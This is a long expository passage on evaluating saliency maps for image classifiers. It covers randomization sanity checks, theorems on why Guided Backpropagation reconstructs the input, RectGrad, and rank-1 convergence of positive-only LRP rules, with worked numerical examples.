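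Adebayo and colleagues report the same failure for Guided Grad-CAM as for Guided Backpropagation, but the evidence for it is weaker. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, so it should be zero wherever the Grad-CAM map is zero. A reviewer of the submitted version pointed out that its Guided Grad-CAM pictures looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the Guided Backpropagation pictures beside them. One corner had no weight in Grad-CAM but was still visible in Guided Grad-CAM. If the maps were multiplied incorrectly, the Guided Grad-CAM pictures only repeat the result for Guided Backpropagation.

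Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. In the paper's main example, a photograph of a junco (a songbird), the bird's outline remained recognisable in both maps after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks. The absolute rank correlation, SSIM and the HOG correlation all reflected this resemblance. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, as the pattern of positive and negative attributions had changed completely.

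On Inception v3, the signed rank correlations of Grad, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients followed the same curve. By that measure, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients, which both multiply by the input, are as sensitive to randomization as the plain gradient. They are considered doubtful only because people judge the maps by eye, and much of the structure they see comes from the input, especially when the maps show absolute values.

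The choice of measure matters for Grad-CAM as well. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as sensitive, although its SSIM on Inception v3 stayed near the top of the range, together with that of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. One reason, given in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), is that coarse maps stay structurally more similar before and after randomization. Grad-CAM starts from a small grid and enlarges it, so most of the picture is smooth whatever the weights are. SSIM computed in small windows will be high for two smooth pictures even if their bright patches lie in different places.

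| Method | Look of the map after randomization | Verdict of Adebayo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Grad | changes | passes |
| Grad-CAM | changes, though SSIM stays high | passes |
| Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients | outline of the object remains, signs change | mixed |
| Guided Backpropagation | hardly changes | fails |
| Guided Grad-CAM | hardly changes, but a reviewer questioned the pictures | fails |

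### Training on shuffled labels

A network with random weights has not learned to classify, so there is no reason to explain its decisions. The data randomization test compares two trained networks with the same architecture. The experimenter trains one on the correct labels and the other on the same images with their labels shuffled, so that a handwritten 3 may be labelled 7. Because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, the second network can fit them only by memorizing each image's label. Adebayo and colleagues trained the networks with shuffled labels until their accuracy on the training images exceeded 95 per cent, but on new images these networks did no better than guessing.

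They then computed maps for the same test images from both networks. If the maps agree, the method does not depend on the relationship between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues illustrate this with CT scans. If an explanation stayed the same after someone assigned diagnoses to the scans at random, it could not have explained how a scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

Grad and SmoothGrad changed substantially between the networks, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients again changed mainly in sign, and the shape of the digit remained clearly visible. This effect also appeared on Fashion-MNIST but was strongest on MNIST, where the background is zero, so any product with the input must be zero there too. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could easily mistake these maps for legitimate explanations, although the network had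 only memorized random labels.

Guided Backpropagation's maps changed visibly in this test, unlike in the parameter test, so its failure here is less complete. The maps still looked plausible, however, because they assigned positive relevance to most of the digit. The inference from this test is also less secure, because the features that help a network memorize an image may be the same ones that help classify it, as a reviewer of the paper objected. Adebayo and colleagues ran the test only on the small networks and did not retrain Inception v3 on shuffled labels.

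### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector would fail both tests because its output depends only on the image. Adebayo and colleagues placed this output beside the maps of Inception v3 for three photographs and found the resemblance striking. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants were the most similar to the edge detector's output by SSIM, and they also changed least under randomization.

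Adebayo and colleagues also multiplied the photograph by the output of the edge detector, to set everything except the edges to zero, and fed the result to the network. For Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the maps of this edges-only picture looked much like the maps of the full photograph.

An object's edges usually coincide with what a viewer already believes is important. A person who sees a bird's outline highlighted beside the label "junco" will tend to accept the outline as the reason for the label, but an edge detector would highlight the same outline for any label. Adebayo and colleagues describe this as a risk of confirmation bias.

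Adebayo and colleagues worked out the gradient of a very small network to see why a network's maps contain edges. The network slides one filter of 3 by 3 weights across a greyscale image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results. The filter covers each pixel at nine positions, and the pixel's gradient is the sum of the filter weights that fall on it at the positions where the ReLU is on. In an area of uniform brightness, all the ReLUs are in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, some ReLUs are on and others are off, so the gradient varies.

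A row of six pixels with the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 shows the effect. The unit at each inner pixel subtracts the left neighbour's value from the right neighbour's. Only the units at the third and fourth pixels are positive, so the score is (x₄ − x₂) + (x₅ − x₃) = 2. The gradient is (0, −1, −1, 1, 1, 0), which is zero except around the jump from 0 to 1. A different filter would give different numbers, but in this kind of network the gradient can still vary only where the activation pattern does.

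The reviewers of Adebayo and colleagues were not fully convinced by the comparison with an edge detector. One objected that a network with one convolutional layer is an edge detector followed by pooling, so a map that shows edges may describe it correctly. Another noted that the maps only partly resemble edge detection, since many of the highlighted parts in the paper's bird pictures were not edges. Trained image classifiers do use edges, so a map full of them proves little by itself. The main evidence against Guided Backpropagation is the parameter test, while the edge detector shows that a method can produce a good-looking picture without using a network.

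### The limits Adebayo and colleagues set on their claim

Adebayo and colleagues describe their work as a step towards more rigorous evaluation rather than a verdict, and they did not try to evaluate every existing method. They treat the two tests as examples, because experimenters could check for many other invariances.

Adebayo and colleagues also acknowledge that a map can be independent of the weights and still reflect the architecture. A convolutional network processes neighbouring pixels together even before training, and earlier work had used networks with random initial weights to remove noise from a picture or fill in missing parts without additional training data. A method that fails the parameter test may therefore reveal something about this built-in bias. They think such a method should be used only where knowledge of the architecture alone is enough for a useful explanation,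 which excludes debugging a particular trained network.

Another limit is that the measures capture a broad notion of similarity but not how similar two maps look to a person. The paper also sets no threshold at which a map counts as unchanged. The missing threshold matters little for Guided Backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed, but it matters a lot for the methods with mixed results. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later made the more basic objection that the choice of classification tasks confounds the results.

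### Later runs of the parameter test

The parameter test has become a common tool. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of methods for evaluating explanations, lists it as a fidelity metric and describes versions that randomize the whole network, single layers, or successive layers from the top or bottom.

The finding on Guided Backpropagation needed an independent check because a reviewer had also wondered whether Adebayo and colleagues had implemented the method correctly. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* applies the cascade to ResNet-50, a different ImageNet network, and again finds Guided Backpropagation insensitive. RectGrad, a stricter variant of the same rule, also fails the test.

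*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports an even more stable map. It rewrites VGG-16 as a difference of two convex functions, then applies SplitLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. Randomizing the last three fully connected layers left the maps almost identical, with a rank correlation of about 1.00 and a HOG correlation of about 0.99. The randomization was partial because the convolutional layers kept their trained weights.

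*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports a broader comparison on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that cuts the image into patches and relates them through attention. The experiment used 565 photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. It randomized the convolutional and linear layers in a cascade from the output to the input and measured the similarity of the maps at the end. The comparison omits Guided Backpropagation, the clearest failure in the tests of Adebayo and colleagues, so it bears only on the methods that passed or had mixed results.

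In each cell below, the absolute rank correlation comes first and the HOG correlation second. Values near zero mean that the map changed.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad | 0.013 / 0.009 | 0.148 / 0.134 | −0.003 / 0.041 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084 / 0.101 | 0.233 / 0.214 | 0.010 / 0.038 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.007 / 0.069 | 0.020 / 0.072 | not reported |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.207 / 0.348 | 0.277 / 0.424 | 0.272 / 0.362 |
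| LRP with ε | 0.341 / 0.457 | 0.250 / 0.393 | 0.165 / 0.300 |
| αβ-LRP | 0.299 / 0.535 | 0.217 / 0.344 | 0.454 / 0.469 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.075 / 0.868 | constant map | 0.131 / 0.867 |

The figures agree with the 2018 results where the two experiments overlap. Grad and Grad-CAM have rank correlations near zero on VGG-16, while Integrated Gradients keeps part of its structure on all three networks. LRP with ε, which approximates Gradient×Input when ε is small, has the highest rank correlation on VGG-16. The rank correlation here uses only absolute values, so the comparison does not retest the finding that the signs change.

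αβ-LRP, which passes on positive and negative contributions separately, kept more of its ranking on the vision transformer than any other method. However, the randomization of that network was incomplete. The normalization layers kept their trained values, as did the projection that computes the queries, keys and values for attention, and this version of αβ-LRP sends its relevance back through the values. Some of the 0.454 may therefore come from trained weights. ResNet-50 likewise kept its trained batch normalization, which Adebayo and colleagues had randomized in Inception v3. That might explain why Grad is further from zero on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16, but the experiment did not separate the two effects.

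KernelSHAP shows how a similarity measure can mislead. It estimates the importance of whole regions of the image by switching them on and off, and it computes the borders of these regions from the image alone. Its HOG correlation of about 0.87 mostly reflects these borders, which don't change when the network is randomized. The rank correlation is much lower because the importance of the regions did change. On ResNet-50, the output of the randomized network no longer depended on the regions, so the map was constant.

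*Playing the Network Backward* also measures whether the calculation behind a map changes even when the map does not. It represents a backward pass as a probability distribution over paths from the class score to the pixels, then computes a distance between two networks' distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they share no paths. The distance rose from the first randomized layer and levelled off near the value for two fully random networks, even for methods whose maps kept some structure. The backward pass therefore changed with the new weights, but summing over paths to get each pixel's value hid much of the change. This change does not help a user who sees only the map, and the paper acknowledges that such a map remains inadequate for debugging.

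*Playing the Network Backward* also cautions, when discussing the good results of Grad and Grad-CAM, that sensitivity does not imply faithfulness. In its experiments on the vision transformer, Grad's rank correlation under randomization was −0.003, the closest to zero of any method, yet Grad had the worst score on all three measures of removal accuracy in the main comparison. One of these measures removes pixels in order of rank, and lower scores are better. Grad scored 8.08 on it, while AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, scored 6.43, although AttnLRP's maps had changed less under randomization, with a rank correlation of 0.124.

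## Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

In the network with three hidden units, Guided Backpropagation gives scores A and B the same map at the input (2, 1). Here h₁ and h₂ are on, and both scores give h₁ a negative weight and h₂ the weight 1. Guided Backpropagation blocks the negative signals, so only h₂ passes a signal back to the pixels, and both maps equal h₂'s input weights, (1, 1). The gradients are (−1, 3) for A and (0.5, 1.5) for B, so raising the first pixel lowers A and raises B, but the guided map shows neither effect.

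Guided Backpropagation discards h₁, the unit that determines which class scores higher. The two scores differ only in their weight on h₁, so A − B = −1.5h₁ at every input, and B scores higher at (2, 1) because h₁ is active there.

What remains looks more like the image. The cosine between map and input is 0.14 for A's gradient and 0.71 for B's, but 0.95 for the guided map. We can derive this tendency for a network with one hidden layer and no biases. If we multiply the guided map by the input and add up the products, each unit that sends a signal contributes its backward signal times its weighted sum. Both are positive, so the total can't be negative, whatever the weights are. For the gradient, the same sum is the class score, which can have either sign.

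However, a map can lean towards the image without redrawing it. When random numbers replaced A's output weights in the earlier example, h₁ received 0.9 and h₂ received −0.4. Guided Backpropagation now passes the signal through h₁ and blocks it at h₂, so the guided map changes from (1, 1) to (0.9, −0.9). Guided Backpropagation would therefore pass the parameter randomization test on this tiny network. The stability that Adebayo and colleagues found requires many more units.

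### Eight filters and one input

The forward pass alone can select filters that resemble the image. For example, suppose a layer has eight hidden units whose weight vectors have length 1 and point in evenly spaced directions, at 22.5°, 67.5°, 112.5° and so on around the circle. The input is (1, 0), which points along 0°. A unit is on if its weight vector lies within 90° of the input, so four are on, at −67.5°, −22.5°, 22.5° and 67.5°. The vertical components of these four weight vectors cancel, so the vectors sum to (2.61, 0), which points exactly along the input.

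The backward pass decides how to combine them. Let each active filter receive a signal of +1 or −1 from the output:

| Signals to the filters at −67.5°, −22.5°, 22.5°, 67.5° | Gradient | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, −1, +1 | (−1.08, 0) | (0.77, 0) |
| +1, +1, −1, −1 | (0, −2.61) | (1.31, −1.31) |
| average over all 16 sign patterns | (0, 0) | (1.31, 0) |

In the first row, the gradient points directly away from the input because the two filters closest to the input in direction have negative signals. Guided Backpropagation drops those two and adds the other two, and the result points along the input. In the second row, the two filters it keeps lie on the same side of the input, so the guided map points 45° away from it.

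Four active filters are too few to guarantee that the ones guided backpropagation keeps are spread evenly around the input. With many filters in every direction, a random half of the active ones will be spread evenly, and the guided map will be close to the average in the last row. The gradient's average is zero, so the gradient map of any particular network shows the deviation from that average, which depends on the weights.

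### The theorems of Nie and colleagues

Nie and colleagues turned this reasoning into two theorems about a random convolutional network with three layers: the image, one convolutional layer with ReLUs, and a fully connected layer that computes the class scores. The network has N filters, each with p weights, and no biases. All weights in both layers are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c. If N is large enough, the theorems state that

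- the Guided Backpropagation map for any class score is approximately the input image, up to scale;
- the gradient and the DeconvNet map are approximately Gaussian noise.

The proof looks at one patch y of the image, the small area that a filter covers at one position. A filter w whose output has weight V in the class score adds max(0, V) · 1[w·y > 0] · w to the guided map at that position. The two random quantities V and w are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages:

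average of max(0, V) = c/√(2π)

average of 1[w·y > 0] · w = c/√(2π) · y/‖y‖

The second line is the eight-filter picture in p dimensions. Among the filters that respond to the patch, the components perpendicular to y cancel, leaving only the component along y. Each patch contributes a copy of itself, scaled to length 1, and putting these copies back in place rebuilds the image.

The gradient uses V instead of max(0, V). V averages to zero, so no copy of the patch appears, and the remaining sum is approximately Gaussian by the central limit theorem. DeconvNet keeps max(0, V) but ignores whether the unit was on. The average of w over all filters is zero, so this map is also noise.

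Two steps in the proof are approximate. Nie and colleagues obtain the image itself by assuming that all patches have the same length ‖y‖, which isn't true of any real photograph. Without this assumption, each pixel is multiplied by a factor that is larger where its surroundings are faint, so the theorem predicts a picture with more even contrast. The gradient also depends slightly on the image, because its covariance contains a term built from the patches. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours, that term accounts for less than 2 per cent of the total variance.

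The gradient should be noisy for this network, because the scores are a random function of the image and the gradient consists of that function's weights. Guided Backpropagation produces a recognisable cat from the same random weights, so the cat can only have come from the input image.

### How many filters the recovery needs

The network needs on the order of p/ε² filters to bring the average over filters within a distance ε of its expected value, where p is the number of weights in each filter. For filters with 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights and ε = 0.1, that is 2,700, which Nie and colleagues round to the order of a thousand. The estimate is an upper bound and leaves out some factors.

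The formula does not depend on the size of the image, because a convolutional filter only has to reproduce its own small patch. A unit in a fully connected layer takes the whole image as input, so p is 224 × 224 × 3, or about 150,000, and the same accuracy would require about 15 million units. Nie and colleagues therefore identify local connections as a second cause of the clear pictures, along with the ReLU in the backward pass.

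Their experiments with a photograph of a tabby cat are consistent with this. A random convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels gave a recognisable guided map, while its gradient and DeconvNet maps were noise. In a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three methods gave noise. Nie and colleagues then shrank the photograph to 64 by 64 pixels so they could test larger networks, and even 70,000 fully connected units could not match a convolutional network with 64 filters. By the formula, an error of 0.1 would require about 14,700 7 by 7 filters, so a person can evidently recognise a cat at a much larger error.

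Nie and colleagues argue that the analysis of the shallow network also applies to deep random networks, because the signals arriving at the first hidden layer are again approximately independent and Gaussian with mean zero. In VGG-16 with random weights, the guided map reproduced the photograph in fine detail. The map from a random ResNet-50 was similar but had a grid-like texture, which they tentatively attribute to the network's skip connections (links that carry a layer's input past the layer).

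### DeconvNet and max pooling

DeconvNet produces noise in theory but crisp pictures in practice, a difference that Nie and colleagues attribute to max pooling. DeconvNet sends each signal back to the position that held the maximum, and the largest value in a neighbourhood usually comes from a unit that was on. The recorded positions therefore largely replace the forward mask that DeconvNet lacks. When Nie and colleagues added max pooling to the random three-layer network, the DeconvNet map changed from noise to a recognisable cat, while the other two methods behaved as before.

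The substitute is imperfect because a neighbourhood may contain no active unit, or several of which only one is selected. Adding filters does not remove these mismatches. Nie and colleagues suggest that the mismatches cause the texture-like artefacts in DeconvNet's pictures.

DeconvNet relies on the pooling record, which also explains why it failed in the network that Springenberg and colleagues built without max pooling. When they inserted pooling after training, Guided Backpropagation worked equally well with and without a record of the maxima, because its forward mask comes from the ReLUs.

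### What training changes

Trained filters point in only some directions. In the first layer they mostly respond to edges, so a patch without an edge may activate none of them, and the guided map then leaves it out. Higher layers filter out more patches. Nie and colleagues therefore describe the result in trained networks as partial image recovery, and note that Guided Backpropagation differs from a linear edge detector because it suppresses some of the background.

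They explain why the result hardly depends on the class by looking at the first fully connected layer of trained VGG-16. The class can affect only the coefficients used to combine the guided maps of that layer's units. If those maps are nearly identical, any combination with positive coefficients gives the same map. As evidence that they are nearly identical, they show that the weights of two randomly chosen units have very similar histograms. This is weak evidence because two unrelated sets of weights can have the same histogram, so for trained networks the explanation depends on the experiments for support.

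The largest of these experiments measured the distance between the maps for two random class scores on each of 10,000 ImageNet images. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for Guided Backpropagation or DeconvNet, both in trained VGG-16 and in a copy with random weights. In the trained network, DeconvNet's maps differed slightly more between the two classes than Guided Backpropagation's did.

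They also changed a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the other two stayed almost the same. Nie and colleagues conclude that the gradient highlights the pixels that matter for a class, but the tests support a narrower conclusion. The gradient of the random network also differed between classes, although that network had learned none, and a gradient can jump between two nearly identical images without any change of label. Only the negative result for Guided Backpropagation is clear, because a map that stays the same when the network's answer changes cannot explain that answer.

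A further experiment located the part of training that does affect guided maps. Nie and colleagues loaded VGG-16's trained weights from the bottom up to a chosen layer and left the rest random. The maps lost more background with each trained convolutional layer, but it made almost no difference whether the fully connected layers were trained. They then randomized one layer of the trained network at a time:

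| Randomized layer | Guided Backpropagation map |
|---|---|
| first convolution | blurry |
| a convolution in the third block | clean, with much of the background |
| a convolution in the fifth block | clean, without the background |

Guided maps of VGG-16 therefore depend somewhat on the network's parameters, mainly those in the early layers. Adebayo and colleagues reported almost no such dependence for Inception v3. The difference may come from the networks or from how closely one looks at the background, but neither network's maps depend much on the layers that turn features into class scores.

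Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, object that the guided maps keep some class information. They compared the maps for two labels in photographs with several labelled objects. Almost exactly the same pixels were non-zero in both maps, as Nie and colleagues would predict. But before normalization, the average values of the two maps differed by 0 to 80 per cent of the larger average, and the usual display hides this difference.

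A difference in the average may only mean that one map is a brighter copy of the other, which would give no information about location. Gu and Tresp scale both maps to the same total in each colour channel, subtract one from the other and keep the positive part. On images altered to fool VGG-16, disturbing the pixels that this difference ranked highest restored more of the network's accuracy than disturbing those chosen by the other methods they tried. The relative values must therefore retain some class information. In the three-unit network they retain none, because the two guided maps are identical.

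### RectGrad

Rectified Gradient, or RectGrad, is an attempt to keep the sharpness of Guided Backpropagation and restore its dependence on the class. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, argue that gradient maps are noisy because networks pass irrelevant features forward. Their rule lets a signal R back through a unit with activation a only if the product of the two exceeds a threshold τ:

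passed down: 1[a · R > τ] · R

Kim and colleagues set τ separately for each layer, usually at the 98th percentile of the products, so only the top 2 per cent of units send a signal. They then multiply the result by the input and set negative values to zero. With τ = 0, the condition holds exactly when the unit is on and its signal is positive, so RectGrad becomes Guided Backpropagation times the input, with negative values set to zero. In practice this happens over a wide range of settings, because most activations in a ReLU network are zero. τ stays near zero from about the 20th to the 80th percentile, and they found that the maps hardly changed over that range.

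Kim and colleagues argue that the theorem about image recovery does not apply to RectGrad, because the product of activation and signal is not Gaussian and the threshold varies by layer. RectGrad could still recover the image even if the proof does not cover it, so their experiments are more relevant. When images were altered to change the predicted class, RectGrad's maps often changed a great deal, but not always.

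They also measured removal accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They overwrote the highest-ranked pixels with a constant, retrained the network and averaged its accuracy over different amounts of removal. Lower accuracy means that the ranking found more important pixels. RectGrad scored 0.539, Guided Backpropagation 0.550 and a random ranking 0.556. The differences were larger when they overwrote the lowest-ranked pixels instead. A lower score again means a better ranking, and RectGrad scored 0.338, Guided Backpropagation 0.427 and the random ranking 0.444. RectGrad is thus mainly good at finding pixels that the network does not need.

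Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie* that RectGrad's maps did not depend on the parameters of later layers, even at the recommended 98th-percentile threshold.

The final multiplication causes a separate error. Brocki and Chung (2020), in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, placed a black box on half of 4,000 photographs and trained a network that detected it with 99.8 per cent accuracy. The box was the only relevant feature, but RectGrad assigned zero to every pixel inside it because black had the value zero. Without the final multiplication, the map highlighted the box. If pixel values are centred around zero, as is usual for ImageNet networks, middle grey pixels are assigned zero instead, which Brocki and Chung show on photographs of great grey owls.

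### Negative filtering and input alignment

Guided Backpropagation, RectGrad and LRP with the z+ rule, which passes on only positive contributions, have different formulas but produce similar pictures. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, propose one explanation for all of them. They define a negative filtering rule as a backward rule that deletes some terms from the gradient's calculation at a layer and thereby increases the match with the layer's input. If a is the list of activations entering the layer, g the signal that the gradient's rule would send down and g′ the filtered signal, the requirement is

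a · g′ > a · g

whenever the filter deletes anything. In the three-unit network, filtering raises this product from 1 to 3 for score A and from 2.5 to 3 for score B. Zheng and colleagues prove that the three rules all qualify, after they set aside scaling factors and the final multiplication by the input.

Their first theorem extends the result of Nie and colleagues. In a random network with one hidden layer and enough units, any negative filtering rule returns approximately the input. The weights need not be Gaussian, only isotropic, meaning that a weight vector is equally likely to point in any direction. Isotropy makes the sideways components cancel.

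In a deep network, the backward signal is no longer independent of the activations after the first filtered layer, so the averages can't be multiplied as before. The second theorem shows that this dependence helps when all the weight vectors of a hidden layer have equal length and are at right angles to one another. A backward signal proportional to the layer's activations then gives a map at least as well aligned with the input, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, as a signal of independent random values does.

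The two active units at (2, 1) show why. Their weight vectors, (1, −1) and (1, 1), are equally long and perpendicular, and their activations are 1 and 3. Weighting the vectors equally gives (2, 0), with an alignment of 0.89. Weighting them by their activations gives (1, −1) + 3 · (1, 1) = (4, 2), exactly twice the input. Units that match the image better have higher activations, so they should count for more in redrawing it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that alignment passes down the network because filtering in an upper layer makes the signal more like the activations below, and such a signal gives a better aligned result in the next layer. This process still works when the upper layers have random weights.

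To check the claim, they applied each rule only to the top layers of VGG-16 and used the ordinary gradient below. As more layers used the filtering rule, the final map became better aligned with the image in both trained and random networks. Alignment was much higher in the random network, whose weight vectors were almost perpendicular and nearly equal in length, as the second theorem requires. The trained network's weight vectors did not meet this requirement, so the proofs do not apply directly to trained networks, although the experiments confirm the tendency that the theory describes.

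### Three tests against other explanations

Zheng and colleagues designed three experiments whose outcomes they expected their theory to predict better than earlier theories did. In the first, they drew VGG-16's weights from a ring-shaped distribution, which is isotropic but not Gaussian. They also tried drawing each weight independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, which favours the diagonal directions. The ring-shaped distribution gave about the same alignment as Gaussian weights. The uniform weights gave much lower alignment and distorted colours.

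The ring result shows that Gaussian weights are not necessary for recovering the image. This does not contradict Nie and colleagues, whose theorem covers only Gaussian weights. The poor result for uniform weights is harder to interpret. A weighted sum of many independent uniform weights is close to Gaussian, so filters with 27 or more weights should still recover most of the image. Lack of isotropy alone seems too small an effect to explain such a gap.

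The second experiment removed weights from the upper layers instead of randomizing them. It kept only 0.25 per cent of the inputs in a fully connected layer and only the first row and column of each convolutional filter. The maps lost far more of their content than after randomization, so they can respond to changes in the upper layers. The insensitivity found by the parameter randomization test is therefore to a particular kind of change, which leaves plenty of weights in all directions. Zheng and colleagues also present the result as evidence against rank-1 convergence, which Sixt and colleagues use to explain positive-only rules. But the convergence theorem excludes some matrices with zero or perpendicular columns, which such drastic removal is likely to create.

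The third experiment tested an explanation by Binder and colleagues that a few large activations survive randomization and dominate the map. Zheng and colleagues started the backward pass from either the largest 10 per cent of a layer's activations or the smallest 10 per cent of its positive activations. The choice affected the map's alignment when they started from the lower layers, but both gave the same result from the higher layers. The picture can therefore form without large activations, at least when the backward pass starts high in the network.

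### Whether the maps show the information used

Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps show the input information the network uses for its decision, rather than scoring the pixels. Part of this claim is well supported. In a trained network, a guided map keeps the patches that activate filters along some path to the output and loses the rest. This explains why the leaves behind a bird disappear, and why removing the highlighted pixels tends to disrupt the output, since many active units depend on them.

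A map can show what reached the upper layers without showing what the network uses for its decision. In the three-unit network, the choice between A and B depends entirely on h₁, but the guided map contains nothing from h₁.

Mahendran and Vedaldi drew a similar distinction in *Salient deconvolutional networks* in 2016. They separated the effect of the unit chosen for explanation from that of the forward pass's record of which ReLUs were on and which positions the pooling selected. Holding the record fixed, they replaced the most active unit of AlexNet with another unit or with a random positive mixture of all units. The pictures barely changed, especially from deep layers, for DeconvNet and for a rule that, like Guided Backpropagation, combines DeconvNet's ReLU mask with the gradient's. The gradient's pictures also looked little changed. They concluded that the forward record largely determines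 the picture, which therefore contains little information about the chosen unit. "Information that passed through the network" would fit these results better than "information used".

Zheng and colleagues tested their reading directly. They rescaled guided maps to the range of ordinary images and fed them back into a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They then compared the contributions of the network's last features to the class score with those for the original image. For one group of images, the map alone produced nearly the same contributions as the original, and the network's original predictions were more often correct than for the other group, where the contributions changed considerably.

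Zheng and colleagues repeated the test on networks with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training to force a chosen label. When the trigger was a distinctive added pattern, the map of the triggered image was usually enough to reproduce the network's response. When the trigger was a slight warping of the whole picture, the map highlighted it but was usually not enough. They explain that the response also depends on the surrounding content.

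The test does find a difference between images whose guided maps suffice and those whose maps do not. But a partial copy of a photograph should often produce a similar response simply because it resembles the photograph. Zheng and colleagues do not report feeding in the output of an edge detector for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the agreement comes from information specific to the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces failures of this kind to using a method to answer a question it was not designed for. Springenberg and colleagues designed Guided Backpropagation to show which parts of an image excite a unit, not why one class scores higher than another.

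## Why positive-only rules and products with the input keep their look

A map can look the same after randomization for reasons other than image recovery, the effect Nie and colleagues described for Guided Backpropagation. Some rules pass only positive contributions from layer to layer, and with enough layers the pattern hardly depends on where the backward pass started. Products with the input show the photograph because the photograph is one of the two factors. Convolution can produce edges even in the plain gradient. Of these, only the positive-only rules discard what the top layers contribute.

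### The z+ rule as a chain of matrices

The z+ rule is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that ignores every negative contribution. A unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among its inputs aᵢ in proportion to their positive contributions alone:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [max(0, aᵢwᵢⱼ) / Σₖ max(0, aₖwₖⱼ)] · Rⱼ

Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation use the same rule. So does αβ-LRP when its weights are α = 1 for positive contributions and β = 0 for negative ones.

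In the network with three hidden units, the rule gives both classes the same picture at the input (2, 1). Scores A and B each receive a negative contribution from h₁ and a positive one from h₂, so the rule assigns all the relevance to h₂. This unit adds the pixel values 2 and 1, so two thirds of its relevance goes to the first pixel and one third to the second. The map is (0.67, 0.33) for A and (1.67, 0.83) for B, and the two look identical when normalized for display.

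That network is so small that both scores depend on the same positive unit. Sixt and colleagues show that depth can remove the difference between two classes' maps, even though the classes usually depend on different units near the output of a deep network.

For a given image, every bracket in the formula is a fixed number that is zero or positive. Each layer therefore multiplies the relevance by a non-negative matrix Z, and the whole map is

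R = Z₁Z₂ ⋯ Zₙ v

Here Z₁ belongs to the layer nearest the pixels, and v contains the chosen class score and zeros for all other classes. Sixt and colleagues proved that such a product approaches a rank-1 matrix as the number of matrices grows, if the matrices are non-negative and their sequence has a limit. All columns of a rank-1 matrix are multiples of a single vector c, so the matrix turns any vector v into a multiple of c. The top layers can then change the map's scale, or flip its sign if the class score becomes negative, but they cannot change its pattern.

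The theorem has conditions:

- The matrices must not grow in size without bound, and none may have a column of zeros.
- The limit of the sequence must not have a column of zeros either.
- No two columns of the limit may be perpendicular.

The identity matrix shows why the last condition is necessary. Its columns are perpendicular and each unit passes its relevance to a single input, so relevance from different units never mixes, regardless of the number of layers.

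### The shrinking cone

The columns of a non-negative matrix lie in the region where no coordinate is negative, and their sums with non-negative weights form a cone. Multiplying the matrix on the right by another non-negative matrix produces new columns that are sums of this kind, so their cone lies inside the old one.

Sixt and colleagues prove this by tracking the cosine of the widest angle between any two columns. The cosine never decreases from one step to the next and cannot exceed 1, so it converges. Except for matrices that the conditions exclude, the limit must be 1, because a lower limit would require the cosine to keep growing by at least a fixed factor, which is impossible.

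A layer with two inputs and two units shows how fast this can happen. Suppose the first unit sends 80 per cent of its relevance to the first input and 20 per cent to the second, while the second unit sends 30 and 70 per cent. The columns of Z are then (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7). If we stack copies of this layer and start with one unit of relevance at the top, the bottom receives

| Layers | Relevance starts at the first unit | Relevance starts at the second unit | Angle between the two |
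|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.30, 0.70) | 53° |
| 2 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.45, 0.55) | 28° |
| 3 | (0.65, 0.35) | (0.525, 0.475) | 14° |
| 10 | (0.6004, 0.3996) | (0.5994, 0.4006) | 0.1° |

Each layer halves the difference between the two maps, and both approach (0.6, 0.4). If the two units stood for a cat and a dog, nobody could tell from the map after ten layers which one it was meant to explain.

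The gradient is also a product of matrices, but these matrices have both positive and negative entries, so the columns of the product need not converge to one direction. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) turns every vector by 45° and stretches it. However many times we multiply this matrix by itself, the columns of the result stay at right angles. LRP-z, the basic rule that equals Gradient×Input, avoids convergence for the same reason.

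The theorem concerns products of infinitely many matrices, but VGG-16 has only 16 layers. Sixt and colleagues therefore simulated chains of random matrices with VGG-16's layer sizes, treating each convolution as if its filters covered a single position. Chains of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, even when half the entries were zero, and after seven multiplications the columns agreed to within the computer's rounding error.

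Convolutions mix relevance more slowly than fully connected layers do. A 1 by 1 filter doesn't move relevance between positions, so convergence happens separately at each position in the image. Overlapping filters do spread relevance between positions. In ResNet-50, the last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 by 7 positions, so a few 3 by 3 filters are enough to connect most of it.

### Tests on trained networks

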